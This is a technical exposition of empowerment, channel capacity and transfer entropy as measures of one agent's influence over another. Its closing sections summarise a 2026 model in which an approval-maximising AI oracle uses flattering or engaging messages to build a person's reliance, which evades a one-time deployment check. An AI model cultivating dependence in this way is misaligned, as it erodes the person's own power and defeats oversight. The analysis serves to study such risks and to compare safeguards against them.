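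When there are too many actions and outcomes to list, researchers estimate a lower bound on the capacity. Van der Heiden and colleagues train one neural network to propose A's actions and another to infer A's action from B's next action. More accurate inferences imply that more information passed from A to B. Imperfect inferences lower the estimate, as does a search that fails to find the best $\omega$. Apart from sampling error, such estimates are therefore more likely to understate A's potential influence than to exaggerate it.

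### Why a uniform choice of actions is not enough

Assuming that A takes every action equally often avoids the maximization, but the result can be far below the maximum when many actions have the same effect. In the veto example the difference is small, since the uniform choice gives 0.758 bits and the maximum is 0.763.

Jung, Polani and Stone (2012), in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, imagine an agent with 100 actions, 99 of which lead to one outcome while the last leads to another. If the agent chooses uniformly, the second outcome occurs 1% of the time and the mutual information is 0.081 bits. The capacity is 1 bit, which the agent reaches by taking the last action half the time and any of the others the rest of the time. The transfer entropy from a supervisor A who vetoes an obedient B in 1% of rounds is also 0.081 bits, because the veto is equally rare. A control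 panel with 99 dead buttons and one that halts B gives its operator as much control as a simple switch, but an operator who presses the buttons uniformly at random halts B in only 1% of rounds.

The uniform figure also depends on how the analyst lists the actions. If we split "stay silent" into 99 kinds of silence, nothing about A or B changes, but the uniform figure drops from 1 bit to 0.081 bits, while the capacity stays at 1 bit.

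Planning several steps ahead makes the problem worse, because action sequences multiply while distinct results may not. Jung and colleagues work through an environment with three states and two actions, in which one state is a trap the agent cannot leave. From the state next to the trap, the agent can always bring about two distinct results, so its capacity is 1 bit at every horizon from one step to five. Choosing uniformly among action sequences also gives 1 bit at one step, but only 0.19 bits at five steps, because most of the 32 possible sequences end in the trap.

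### Longer horizons and feedback

Many effects take more than one step to appear. The simplest way to include them is to treat each sequence of A's actions as a single large action and compute the capacity as before. This is the *open-loop* version, in which A commits to the whole sequence in advance. The computation grows quickly with the number of steps, because each iteration of the Blahut–Arimoto method that Jung and colleagues use compares every sequence with every other. With two actions available at each step, ten steps give 1,024 sequences and about a million comparisons, and twenty steps give about a trillion comparisons.

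The analyst must also decide whether the output is B's last response or the whole record of its responses. Over ten rounds with 90% obedience, A's capacity is 7.63 bits if the output is the whole record, but still 0.763 bits if it is the last response. Capacity to the whole record increases with the number of rounds, so capacities are comparable only over the same number of rounds.

The maximum also depends on which policies A may use. Capdepuy distinguishes four classes of policies, according to whether A's later actions may depend on its earlier ones and whether they may depend on what has happened in between. Suppose B waits for two instructions, follows them if they agree and tosses a coin if they conflict. A can convey a full bit if it can repeat its first instruction, but at most half a bit if it must draw the two independently.

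The *closed-loop* version lets A respond to what B does. Suppose B understands only one of two languages in each round, chosen at random, and each of its replies reveals which language it will understand next. A can say "halt" or "proceed" in either language, and B tosses a coin if the order is in the wrong one. If A reads the replies, it can always use the right language, so it controls B completely and conveys 1 bit per round. If A has to fix all its orders in advance, the *open-loop* case, half of them will be in the wrong language on average, and A can convey at most half a bit per round. When A knows which language B will understand first, its capacity over ten rounds is 10 bits closed-loop and 5.5 bits open-loop.

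Capdepuy distinguishes two benefits of knowing the state. This knowledge helps to tell apart the effects of different actions, as knowing the daily code did in the earlier example. It also lets the agent adapt its actions to the situation, as A does here by switching languages.

Once A can respond to B, ordinary mutual information is the wrong thing to maximize. In the earlier example of a B that ignores A and tosses coins, a search for the policy with the highest mutual information would reward A for copying the tosses. Directed information gives no credit for that, so the closed-loop capacity over $n$ rounds is the largest directed information,

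$$C_n(s) = \max \sum_{i=1}^{n} I(A^i;\, B_i \mid B^{i-1}, s),$$

where the maximum is over every rule that chooses A's next action from the history so far. Engineers know this quantity as feedback capacity. By Capdepuy's account, it took almost ten years after Massey's paper for Tatikonda to formulate it this way and to provide algorithms for computing it.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use the closed-loop form because the person in their model sees the state while acting. The policies considered in the maximum include fixed action sequences, so the closed-loop capacity is never below the open-loop capacity. The closed-loop capacity is also at most $n$ times the logarithm of the number of actions.

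It is less clear how often feedback makes a real difference. Feedback adds nothing to a channel without memory, so ten rounds of the veto example carry 7.63 bits with or without it. Salge and colleagues expected feedback to make little difference in most settings and to require much more computation, although they cite an example of Capdepuy's in which it increases empowerment. I expect feedback to matter more for influencing another agent than for moving around a maze, because an agent's readiness to respond often changes from moment to moment and is visible in its behavior.

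In recent work, Ji and colleagues build in feedback by replacing fixed action sequences with *skills*, each of which is a complete policy that reacts to events. In the language example, one skill would be "tell B to halt in whichever language it understands". They measure the information between the choice of skill and a state at a random later time, and take the maximum over all sets of skills. Because the skill is chosen before B does anything, B's behaviour can't affect the choice, and ordinary mutual information is safe to use. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (2026) takes the same approach, which requires maximizing over policies to estimate potential empowerment.

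### What must be known

Every method above requires the full channel, but a log of two agents' behaviour supplies only the rows for actions that A took. If A has never vetoed, then however long the log is, the probability $h$ that B would halt after a veto could be anything from 0 to 1, so by the formula above A's capacity could be anything from 0 to 1 bit.

A few vetoes considerably narrow the range of possible values for A's capacity. If A has vetoed ten times and B has halted every time, we can be 95% confident that B obeys at least 74% of vetoes, which puts A's capacity at 0.55 bits or more. If B has halted after each of a hundred vetoes, the lower bound rises to 0.90 bits. Both figures assume that the vetoes and halts had no common cause, such as the alarm in the earlier example.

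A supervisor who vetoes often can leave the same gap in the log by being consistent. The strict rule-enforcer is never silent in the risky state, so the log has no record of what B does there without a veto. A's capacity in that state is 1 bit if B would otherwise have stayed at risk, and zero if B would have returned to safety anyway. The log is consistent with both.

An experimenter can fill in the missing entries by setting A's action at random in some rounds. But testing the veto stops B's work, and testing the strict enforcer's silence means deliberately leaving B at risk.

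Using a model of B can avoid those drawbacks. If B is a program, an analyst can run a copy, give the copy a veto in each state of interest and count how often it halts. The table's accuracy depends on how closely the copy and the situations it faces match the real B and its situations.

A model learned from a log of B's past behaviour is weaker, because it has the same gaps as the log. Jung and colleagues fit a separate model for each action, using only the occasions on which the agent took that action. If the agent never took an action, predictions for that action would come entirely from the modeller's prior assumptions. Their learning agent fills such gaps by exploring, and updates its model as it goes.

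Salge and Polani point out that empowerment computed from a learned model treats ignorance like noise, since both make the result of an action harder to predict. If an analyst doesn't know how obedient B is and averages evenly over every value of $h$, the table will show a one-half chance of a halt after a veto, and the capacity will be 0.322 bits. The analyst would get the same number for a B known to toss a coin at every veto. When B's obedience is unknown, that number is a poor guide to how much A could do, and it would be more honest to report the range from 0 to 1 bit.

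The same problem arises when A assesses its own influence. *Active Inference* (2026) distinguishes *objective* empowerment, which uses the true effects of an agent's actions, from *subjective* empowerment, which uses the effects the agent believes they have. If B is obedient, A has an objective transfer empowerment of 1 bit, but if A wrongly believes its veto button is disconnected, its subjective transfer empowerment is zero.

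## How realized and potential influence are related

When a supervisor vetoed in 1% of rounds, its realized influence over a fully obedient B was 0.081 bits and its potential influence was 1 bit. With 90% obedience, the figures were 0.069 and 0.763 bits. Realized influence was smaller in both cases, and a short proof shows that it can never exceed potential influence if the two measurements match in certain respects.

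### The ordering and its proof

Take a state $s$ and hold B's policy fixed, so that the channel $p(y \mid s, a)$ doesn't change either. Realized influence is the mutual information through this channel when A draws its actions from its present policy $\pi_A(a \mid s)$. Potential influence is the highest mutual information that any distribution $\omega(a \mid s)$ achieves through the same channel. A's present policy is one of those distributions, so

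$$I_{\pi_A}(A_t; Y_{t+1} \mid s) \;\le\; \max_{\omega} I_{\omega}(A_t; Y_{t+1} \mid s) = \mathfrak{E}_{A\to B}(s).$$

Abel and colleagues define empowerment relative to a set of policies, as the most directed information that any policy in the set achieves. If the set contains only A's present policy, their formula gives A's realized influence. Adding other policies to the set can't lower the maximum, so A's potential influence is at least as large as its realized influence. This version of the argument applies even when the interaction lasts many rounds and A reacts to B.

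The difference between the two sides is the capacity margin. An identity that Ji and colleagues use in one of their proofs gives its exact size. Let $q^*$ be the distribution of outcomes when A uses its channel at full capacity. If A currently takes only actions that the capacity-achieving policy also takes, then

$$\mathfrak{E}_{A\to B}(s) - I_{\pi_A}(A_t; Y_{t+1} \mid s) = \sum_y p_{\pi_A}(y \mid s)\,\log_2 \frac{p_{\pi_A}(y \mid s)}{q^*(y \mid s)}.$$

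The right-hand side is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. An obedient B now halts in 1% of rounds, but would halt in half of them if A used the channel fully. The divergence between these two distributions is 0.919 bits, which is 1 minus 0.081. With 90% obedience, it is about 0.69 bits. If A also takes actions that the capacity-achieving policy avoids, the margin can be larger than the divergence.

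The proof requires that both figures describe the same channel, that A's current policy is in the class being maximized over, and that the probabilities are causal. Analysts can easily violate any of these assumptions without noticing.

### Comparing different channels

In the earlier example, B switches between running and halted whenever A signals. If A signals in half of all rounds, the transfer entropy is 1 bit, because it conditions on B's last state. Now suppose the capacity is computed without conditioning on that state, and B is equally likely to be running or halted. B is then equally likely to end up in either state whether or not A signals, so the capacity is zero and realized influence appears to exceed it. If both calculations condition on B's last state, both give 1 bit.

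James, Barnett and Crutchfield (2015), in *Information Flows?*, use the same example to argue that the bit could equally be credited to B, because neither A's past nor B's past alone predicts B's next state, but together they determine it. This is a fair objection to the word "transfer". Whether A can see B's state matters more for measuring what A can do. A can choose B's next state if it sees the current one, but otherwise it can only choose whether to flip B, without knowing which state will result.

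Realized and potential influence must also be measured over the same period. A supervisor who vetoes in 20% of rounds and is obeyed 90% of the time realizes 5.86 bits over ten rounds, more than the one-round capacity of 0.763 bits.

Averages over states are harder to compare because they depend on A's current policy. The supervisor who tossed a coin whenever B was in the risky state had a transfer entropy of 0.286 bits. That is higher than the average capacity under the strict rule-enforcer, who always vetoed in that state, which was 0.261 bits, even though both supervisors have the same capacity in each state. The coin-tosser leaves B in the risky state more often, and a veto matters most there. When capacity is weighted by how often the coin-tosser's policy leads to each state, it averages 0.367 bits, so capacity again exceeds realized influence. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues avoid the problem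 by comparing all their quantities at one fixed starting state.

### Leaving the present policy out of the class

In the example where B understands a different language from round to round, A has a capacity of 10 bits over ten rounds if it can read B's replies and 5.5 bits if it can't. If A reads the replies, it may realize all 10 bits, which is 4.5 bits more than the supposed maximum of an analyst who computed only the open-loop capacity of 5.5 bits.

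The trapdoor channel, a well-studied case that David Blackwell introduced in 1961, shows the same effect. In terms of agents, B always has one pending instruction. Each round A adds another, and B carries out one of the two at random and keeps the other. *Capacity of the Trapdoor Channel with Feedback* proves that if A sees what B does, the capacity is the base-2 logarithm of the golden ratio, about 0.694 bits per round. Without feedback, *Computable Upper Bounds on the Capacity of Finite-State Channels* (2019) places the capacity between 0.572 and 0.585 bits. The exact value has been much harder to find, and *The Asymptotic Capacity of the Grabbag Channel With and Without Feedback* (November 2026) still gave only an interval. But even the upper bound is below the capacity with feedback, so A can realize more than the open-loop capacity by watching B.

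The gap can be much larger. In *Variational Intrinsic Control* (Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra, 2016), an agent crosses a checkerboard where only left and right moves are safe on half of the squares, and only up and down moves on the other half. A wrong move sends the agent to a corner, where it stays stuck for a long time. Because moves sometimes fail, an agent that doesn't observe its position will soon lose track of which kind of square it is on. The exact open-loop capacity inside this area therefore falls as the planned sequence gets longer, whereas an agent that observes its position can cross safely. In a separate test on a noisy 25-by-25 grid with four rooms, trained agents could reliably reach about 4.7 distinguishable end states open-loop and 45.9 closed-loop, or 2.2 and 5.5 bits. The true capacities in this test could be higher, since these figures reflect only what training achieved.

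A class can also leave out policies with memory. The B described earlier waits for two instructions, follows them if they agree and tosses a coin if they conflict. Suppose A wants B halted on half of all days and running on the others, and gives the same instruction twice each day. A's rule needs no memory on any given day. But to someone who doesn't know what A wants, the first instruction predicts the second, so averaged over days A behaves as if its policy had memory. It conveys one bit, twice as much as the best policy that draws the two instructions independently. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues deal with the same issue in their proof by maximizing over policies that can depend on all past actions and states.

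### Mistaking a common cause for influence

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin out of sight in every round. A copies the result immediately and B copies it one step later. B's past consists of earlier tosses, so it says nothing about B's next action, but A's latest action determines it completely. The transfer entropy is therefore

$$T_{A\to B} = H(B_{t+1} \mid B_t^{(k)}) - H(B_{t+1} \mid B_t^{(k)}, A_t) = 1 - 0 = 1 \text{ bit}.$$

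If an experimenter sets A's action, B still copies the coin. B's two actions each have probability one half whatever A does, so the rows of the causal table are identical and the capacity is zero, one bit less than the transfer entropy.

The ordering fails because transfer entropy uses the observed probabilities $p(b \mid a)$ and causal capacity uses the interventional ones, $p(b \mid \hat a)$. The proof works when the two are equal, as in the veto example. Checking the timing doesn't expose the problem, because A does act first. Recording the coin would help, as recording the alarm did in the earlier example.

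Lizier and Prokopenko found this kind of false influence in their cellular automaton. Each cell can affect only its immediate neighbours in one step, so a cell two places away has no effect. The transfer entropy from that cell still looked much like that from the adjacent one, because the two cells' states were correlated. The transfer entropy from the farther cell vanished when they also conditioned on the cells in between.

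That correction isn't available when the common cause is hidden. *Towards a robust approach to infer causality in molecular systems* (2025) describes a simulated physical system with three variables, one of them unobserved. Transfer entropy suggested a one-way causal link between the two observed variables, but the unobserved variable was driving both.

Feedback causes a similar error if an analyst uses ordinary mutual information. When B ignored A and tossed coins, and A copied the results, the two shared 999 bits over 1,000 rounds even though the capacity was zero. Tatikonda and Mitter explain in *The Capacity of Channels with Feedback* that a table giving B's whole record for each possible record of A's is no longer a correct model of the channel, because A's later actions depend on what B did earlier. Directed information fits the correct model, which is a sequence of tables, one for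 each step, giving B's next response for every possible past.

Observation can also underestimate influence, as transfer entropy did for the two units that copied each other. *Quantifying causal influences* (2012) adds that when the copying is noisy, transfer entropy is no longer zero but still gets the size of the effect wrong. Underestimates don't violate the ordering, but they make the capacity margin look larger than it is.

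### Potential and effective empowerment

Ji and colleagues build the ordering into their definitions, which concern the information that an agent's choice of skill $Z$ in state $s$ carries about its state $S_+$ at a random later time. *Effective empowerment* is that information for a particular set of skills $\pi$. *Potential empowerment* is the most that any set of skills and any distribution over them can achieve:

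$$E_{\text{eff}}(\pi, s) = I_{\pi}(Z; S_+ \mid s), \qquad E_{\text{pot}}(s) = \max_{\pi,\; p(z \mid s)} I_{\pi}(Z; S_+ \mid s).$$

In the first definition, $Z$ follows a uniform distribution. This doesn't restrict the definition if skills vary continuously, because relabelling a set of skills can produce any distribution. For example, A could draw a number uniformly between 0 and 1 and veto if it is below 0.01. If we take the output to be B's response, A's effective empowerment over an obedient B is then 0.081 bits, the same as A's realized influence.

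A uniform distribution over finitely many skills can be too restrictive. Ji and colleagues give an example equivalent to a B that obeys half of A's vetoes. With two equally likely skills, A can reach at most 0.311 bits. The capacity is 0.322 bits, which A reaches by vetoing in 40% of rounds. An A that actually vetoed at that rate would therefore exceed the maximum for two equally likely skills.

Ji and colleagues also interpret both quantities in terms of waiting times. If A vetoes an obedient B in 1% of rounds, a halt takes 100 rounds on average, but only one if A commits to a veto. The saving, measured as the base-2 logarithm of that ratio, is 6.64 bits. For the outcome "proceed", commitment saves only about 0.0145 bits. The average saving, weighted by how often each outcome occurs, is again 0.081 bits. Potential empowerment is the largest average saving that A could arrange.

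Effective empowerment counts only the information that comes from A's choice of skill. If A acts partly at random while following a skill, that randomness counts as noise, though it may still affect B. Realized influence, as this reference defines it, includes the effects of both the choice of skill and the randomness.

### From goals to capacity

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues make a similar distinction, with a person's goal in place of the skill. A, the person, has one of $N$ possible goals, $G$, which stays the same for a fixed number of steps. The robot, B, follows a fixed policy and doesn't know the goal. Their main theorem links four quantities:

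$$F(s) \;\le\; I(G; \xi \mid s) \;\le\; I(A \to \xi \mid s) \;\le\; \mathfrak{E}_A(s),$$

where $\xi$ is the sequence of states that follows. The second quantity, *goal revelation*, is how much an observer of those states learns about which goal A was pursuing. The third is the directed information that A's actual behaviour generates, and the last is A's closed-loop capacity.

The first quantity, $F(s)$, is a lower limit on revelation that comes from how often A attains its goals. It requires that the goals be equally likely, that no sequence of states satisfy two of them and that none be satisfied at the start. An observer can then guess that A wanted whichever goal it attained. If A attains its goal with average probability $c$, the guess is right at least that often. A standard result, Fano's inequality, limits how uncertain such an observer can be on average, which gives

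$$F(s) = \log_2 N - h_2(1-c) - (1-c)\log_2(N-1),$$

where $h_2$ is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with the given probability. This is the simplest form, without discounting for delay, and $F$ is zero if $c$ is below $1/N$.

The link from revelation to directed information holds because the goal affects the states only through A's actions. The usual rule that processing a signal can't add information about its source doesn't apply directly when A reacts to what happens. Suppose the states are pure noise and A's only action is to report whether the first state was the one it wanted. The states then give information about the goal only once we know A's report. The proof therefore uses directed information, which excludes what later actions reveal about earlier states. The last link is the basic ordering.

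In the veto example, suppose A is equally likely to want B halted or running, A vetoes exactly when it wants B halted, and B obeys 90% of vetoes. A then gets what it wants 95% of the time, and the four quantities are 0.714, 0.758, 0.758 and 0.763 bits. They are close here, but each can be large while the one below it is zero. The paper shows this with a board of useless switches and an interface that scrambles its user's goals.

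The paper's channel runs from a person's actions to the state of the whole environment and includes the robot's policy. To study A's influence over B, we would have to replace the full sequence of states with B's own states and use goals about those states, such as "B is halted". The upper bounds on $F$ still hold if we also condition on anything else that A sees and that affects B.

In the daily code example, suppose A knows the code, always gives the right signal, and is equally likely to want B halted or running. B then always does what A wants, so its behaviour reveals one bit about A's goal. To someone who doesn't know the code, A's signals and B's behaviour are unrelated, and the directed information between them is zero. Once the code is known, the directed information is also one bit. Even without the code, B's behaviour can't reveal more about A's goal than the capacity from A to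 the whole environment, because B's states are part of the environment's. This limit would fail if B learned the goal by some other route, since B could then do what A wanted without any action by A.

### Why purposeful behaviour leaves capacity unused

The distance from revelation to capacity has two parts:

$$\mathfrak{E}_A(s) - I(G;\xi \mid s) = \underbrace{\mathfrak{E}_A(s) - I(A \to \xi \mid s)}_{\text{capacity margin}} + \underbrace{I(A \to \xi \mid G, s)}_{\text{goal-blind influence}}.$$

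*Goal-blind influence* is the effect of variation in A's actions that A's goal doesn't explain, such as exploration or mistakes. Suppose B is fully obedient and A is equally likely to want B halted or running. If A does the opposite of what it wants 10% of the time, its actions still carry one full bit to B, so the capacity margin is zero. Of that bit, 0.531 bits reflect A's goal, and the other 0.469 bits are goal-blind influence that comes from A's mistakes.

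If A pursues each goal by a deterministic rule, goal-blind influence is zero, because anyone who knew the goal could predict each action from what had happened so far. Realized influence then equals goal revelation, which can't exceed $\log_2 N$ for N possible goals, however many things A could do. For example, a dispatcher who can send B to any of eight depots has a capacity of 3 bits, but if the dispatcher has only two possible goals, each to get B to a particular depot, realized influence is at most 1 bit.

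The gap between potential and realized influence grows over time. Over ten rounds, A's capacity over an obedient B is 10 bits, but a supervisor who wants B either halted for all ten or running for all ten uses at most 1 bit. The extreme case is the strict rule-enforcer, which has one permanent goal, keeping B safe, and follows a deterministic rule to pursue it. Its realized influence is therefore zero, and its margin equals its full capacity.

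To use its full capacity over an obedient B, A would have to veto at random half the time, which few goals require. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues therefore don't treat the margin of unused capacity as a defect in a person's behaviour. They describe maximizing directed information and pursuing a goal as opposite activities, because maximizing directed information requires randomness that pursuing a goal tends to eliminate.

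### How closely the measures agree in random environments

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compared potential and realized influence in 1,000 randomly generated environments, which were not designed to separate the two. Each environment had 50 states. In every state, a person had eight actions, each with randomly drawn probabilities of leading to five outcomes. These outcomes were also the person's possible goals, all equally likely, and the person always took the action most likely to achieve the current goal.

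The ordering held in all 50,000 states. Mean capacity was 0.585 bits and mean realized information was 0.497 bits, or 85% of capacity. Realized information equaled goal revelation because the person acted deterministically. The lower limit from goal attainment averaged 0.274 bits. Most of the 2.32 bits of uncertainty about the goal remained after the outcome, mainly because different actions often led to the same result. Only 0.138 bits of the remaining uncertainty arose because the person took the same action for two different goals.

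The states of an environment ranked similarly by capacity and by realized information, with an average rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.751. Two randomly chosen states were in the same order on both measures about 88% of the time. The same state ranked highest on both in 57.8% of environments, against the 2% expected by chance. Even when the top states differed, the difference in rank was usually small. On average, the state with the most realized information was at the 98th percentile for capacity. The correlation was weaker in larger environments, falling from 0.863 with four actions and three outcomes to 0.700 with twelve actions and eight outcomes.

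The paper acknowledges that these conditions favour agreement, because the person might want any of the outcomes. Equally likely goals also make the person's actions vary widely, which brings realized information close to capacity. By contrast, the supervisor who vetoes in 1% of rounds, with 90% obedience, uses only about 9% of the available capacity.

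## How the influenced agent's own policy sets the channel

Every capacity so far was calculated with B's policy held fixed. When B obeyed 90% of vetoes, the other 10% entered the channel table as noise, and A's potential influence was 0.763 bits. But this disobedience is part of B's policy. If B became more obedient, A's potential influence would rise, and if B ignored A, it would fall to zero, even though A had not changed.

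### Whose policies the maximum covers

A's action affects B's behaviour in two steps. It changes what B observes, and B's policy then turns that observation into an action. Writing $o$ for the observation, the channel is

$$p(b \mid s, a) = \sum_o p(o \mid s, a)\,\pi_B(b \mid o).$$

The first factor describes the world and the second describes B. "Maximized over policies" normally means over A's policies only, with $\pi_B$ held fixed. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues hold the robot's policy fixed, and van der Heiden and colleagues let the listener keep responding according to its own policy. The analyst chooses A's actions freely, as Salge and Polani describe for a single agent, while B's actions still depend on what B senses.

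We could also treat B's policy as something to choose. If B chooses it to help A, we get an upper limit on A's influence. If B chooses it to resist A, we get the influence that B can't refuse. For any one state, the three figures come in a fixed order:

$$\min_{\pi_B}\max_{\omega} I(A_t; Y_{t+1} \mid s) \;\le\; \max_{\omega} I_{\pi_B}(A_t; Y_{t+1} \mid s) \;\le\; \max_{\pi_B}\max_{\omega} I(A_t; Y_{t+1} \mid s).$$

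The three can differ widely. In one case, A is the supervisor whose vetoes B obeys 90% of the time. In another, A physically carries B to one of eight depots. The depots are in pairs, and B can walk only from a depot to its partner. B currently stays where A puts it 90% of the time.

| B's policy | A gives orders | A carries B to a depot |
|---|---|---|
| As it is now | 0.763 | 2.531 |
| Chosen to help A | 1 | 3 |
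| Chosen to resist A | 0 | 2 |

The upper limit depends on how many signals A can send and how many responses B has, so it describes the connection between the two agents and reveals very little about B. An agent that has never responded to a veto would also score 1 bit, because a policy of obeying is available to it. The limit can still be useful to a designer who is free to choose B's policy, as when van der Heiden and colleagues train listeners to respond more.

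The figure under resistance is zero if A can influence B only through B's decisions, since B can always ignore what it hears. Here, A still determines which of the four pairs of depots B ends up in, no matter how B walks, which gives 2 bits.

But resistance in this sense can include what most people would call surrender. Suppose A can cut B's power, and we measure whether B is running or halted. B can reduce A's capacity to zero by halting permanently of its own accord, because cutting the power then makes no difference. A minimum over B's policies is therefore informative only if we restrict it to policies B would be willing to follow, which requires knowing something about what B wants.

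For most purposes, the sensible choice is to hold B's policy fixed, because we can then measure what A could do to B as B is now.

### An adviser whom B can ignore

Suppose A can only give advice. B follows the advice with probability $e$ and otherwise takes a default action. A has two messages, one recommending the default and the other an alternative. If A recommends the default, B takes it whether or not it follows the advice. If A recommends the alternative, B takes it with probability $e$. This is the veto channel, with $e$ in place of the probability that B obeys. By the earlier formula, the capacity is about 0.055 bits at $e = 0.1$, 0.322 at $e = 0.5$ and 0.763 at $e = 0.9$. A's potential influence rises about fourteenfold as $e$ rises ninefold from 0.1 to 0.9, because at low compliance a default action carries almost no information about which message A sent.

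The figures also depend on what B does when it ignores A. They change if B then chooses between the two actions by coin toss, or takes a third action that A never recommends.

| Probability of following advice | Default is one of the two advised actions | Default is a coin toss between them | Default is a third action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.055 | 0.007 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.322 | 0.189 | 0.5 |
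| 0.9 | 0.763 | 0.714 | 0.9 |

When B acts erratically, A's influence is harder to see, because B often does by chance what A could have told it to do. If B instead defaults to a third action whenever it doesn't take A's advice, its behaviour always shows whether it took the advice, and the capacity is exactly $e$ bits.

In that last case, A gains a great deal from having more actions to recommend. If A can recommend any of $N$ actions, none of them the default, the capacity is $e \log_2 N$. An adviser with 1,024 possible recommendations, whom B follows only one time in ten, has a capacity of 1 bit, the same as a supervisor with a single veto that B always obeys. The two may not be equally powerful, but it would be a mistake to dismiss the adviser because B usually ignores it.

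### When reliance grows with use

B could ignore the adviser in any given round, so the adviser's influence under resistance is always zero, which is the usual reason for thinking that advice is harmless. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, argues that this freedom applies to a single exchange, and that the share of advice a person follows can drift over a long relationship. In one of the paper's examples, someone asks an assistant for driving directions, finds that they are usually right and stops checking them. A year later, they follow the route turn by turn and couldn't reconstruct it alone.

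Oberman's adviser is an AI system that can only talk, known in the AI safety literature as an oracle, and the agent it advises is a person. In the letters used here, A is the oracle, B is the person and $e_t$ is B's reliance in round $t$. The model has two equations:

$$x_{t+1} \sim (1-e_t)\,T_0(\cdot \mid x_t) + e_t\,D(\cdot \mid x_t, m_t),$$

$$e_{t+1} = (1-\delta)\,e_t + \eta(m_t)\,(1-e_t).$$

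In the first equation, B does what it would have done anyway with probability $1-e_t$ and follows the message $m_t$ with probability $e_t$. $T_0$ and $D$ give the probabilities of each next state in these two cases. The second equation describes how B's reliance $e_t$ changes. A message builds reliance at a rate $\eta(m_t)$, which is high for flattering or engaging messages, and the effect shrinks as B approaches full reliance. Reliance also fades at a rate $\delta$. If A's messages keep $\eta$ constant, reliance settles at $\eta/(\eta+\delta)$.

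For the two-message adviser, the recursion shows how quickly a capacity measurement can go out of date. Suppose B starts by following 10% of the advice, reliance never fades, and each message closes 1% of the remaining gap to full reliance. B will follow half of the advice after 59 rounds and 90% after 219. An analyst who measured capacity at the start would expect 100 rounds to carry at most 5.5 bits. The capacity over those rounds is about 28 bits, because each message also raises the channel's capacity for later ones. The analyst could avoid the error by treating reliance as part of the state and computing capacity over the whole period.

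#### Two definitions of power

Oberman doesn't measure power in bits. The person's power is what they can guarantee for themselves whatever the oracle says:

$$W_u(x, e) = \max_{\pi_B}\,\min_{\sigma_A}\, V_u^{\pi_B, \sigma_A}(x, e).$$

Here $u$ is a utility function, $V_u$ is the total discounted utility, $\pi_B$ is a plan for B and $\sigma_A$ is a rule by which A chooses messages. B's power is the collection of these values, one for every possible $u$. The definition takes the worst case over messages, so B's power doesn't depend on whether A intends harm. Oberman connects this choice with the republican idea of freedom as non-domination.

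The oracle's power is the furthest it could move the world from the course it would take without advice:

$$\mathrm{Dev}(x, e) = \sup_{\sigma_A}\, \mathrm{TV}\!\left(f_x^{\sigma_A, e},\, f_x^{0}\right).$$

The two $f$ terms give the share of discounted time spent on each state-action pair, with and without the oracle. Total variation (TV) is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. The supremum is over A's policies only, while B keeps to its default plan, so this is a potential quantity of the usual kind. Both definitions hold reliance fixed at its present level.

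In a single round, a message that directs B away from its default shifts B's behaviour by exactly $e$. At $e = 0.1$ the two-message adviser therefore has a one-round power of 0.1 on Oberman's definition and a capacity of 0.055 bits. The measures differ because capacity compares A's options with one another, whereas Oberman compares them with A's absence. If A had only one message, and it always pushed B away from the default, A's capacity would be zero because it would have nothing to choose between, but its power on Oberman's definition would still be $e$. Oberman also rejects empowerment as a measure of what a person has lost, arguing that a figure in bits does not show whether they can still get what they value.

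If a further condition that Oberman calls echo holds, more reliance never raises person B's guarantee or lowers oracle A's power. Echo means that for anything B might do, A has messages recommending it that lead to the same results. An oracle with more reliance can then imitate one with less by using the extra share to tell B to do what B would have done anyway. Without echo, more reliance can leave A worse off, for example if A can say only "do the second thing" but would prefer B to do the first.

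An oracle that always echoes B's own choice doesn't change B's behavior, so B performs as well as it would alone. Even so, the more B relies on the oracle, the less B could guarantee if the messages changed.

#### When building reliance pays

Oberman next asks when an oracle would choose to build reliance. In each round it can either simply answer or send a message that builds reliance at rate $\eta$ but earns $c$ less approval. Approval also rises by $\alpha$ for each unit of reliance, because a person who already defers to the oracle is less inclined to second-guess it. The oracle maximizes total approval, weighting each round $\gamma$ times as much as the one before, so an oracle with $\gamma$ near 1 is patient.

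One reliance-building message to a person with no reliance costs $c$ now. It brings $\alpha\eta$ in the next round and a slowly shrinking amount in every round after that, for a discounted total of $\gamma\alpha\eta/(1-\gamma(1-\delta))$. The total exceeds the cost when $\gamma$ is above

$$\gamma^* = \frac{c}{\alpha\eta + c(1-\delta)}.$$

Below this threshold, the best policy is always to answer, and any existing reliance fades or, if $\delta$ is zero, stays where it is. Above it, when reliance doesn't fade, the oracle does best to build reliance at the start of the relationship and then stop once it reaches

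$$\hat e = 1 - \frac{c(1-\gamma)}{\alpha\eta\gamma}.$$

With $\alpha = 1$ and $c = \eta = 0.1$, the threshold is 0.5. An oracle with $\gamma = 0.45$ never builds reliance. At 0.55 it builds reliance for two rounds, from zero to 0.19, and at 0.9 it continues until reliance is at least 8/9. If reliance does fade, there is no such formula for the stopping point, and the oracle may never stop. Oberman computes that with a fading rate of 0.05 and $\gamma = 0.9$, the oracle keeps building reliance indefinitely, and reliance settles at two thirds.

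#### What a check at deployment misses

Suppose an inspector confirms at deployment that B follows none of the oracle's advice. The two-message channel then has zero capacity. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and the other numbers as above, the oracle's best policy is to spend 21 rounds building reliance, after which the capacity is about 0.75 bits. A more patient oracle would go further. Oberman proves that for any certified starting level below full reliance, and any limit on the person's loss short of total loss, there is a degree of patience at which the oracle pushes the loss past that limit. A bound based only on the starting level, and not on how long the relationship will last, therefore can't rule out any loss short of total loss.

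Checking individual messages doesn't help either. A message can build reliance while recommending what B was going to do anyway, so a test of how far each message shifts B's behaviour would find nothing. But the theorem concerns an inspector who checks only once. An inspector who repeatedly measured how often B followed advice would see the rate rise, and Oberman's paper does not cover such adaptive schemes.

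Two other safeguards do better. A cap that holds reliance below $\bar e$ limits what B loses from the channel at any time to $\bar e/(1-\gamma)^2$, but with $\gamma = 0.9$ and a cap of 5%, this bound still allows a loss of half the total value. The cap also can't reverse changes the oracle has already made to the world. Resetting reliance to zero at regular intervals weakens the oracle's incentive to invest, because it leaves too little time to recover the investment.

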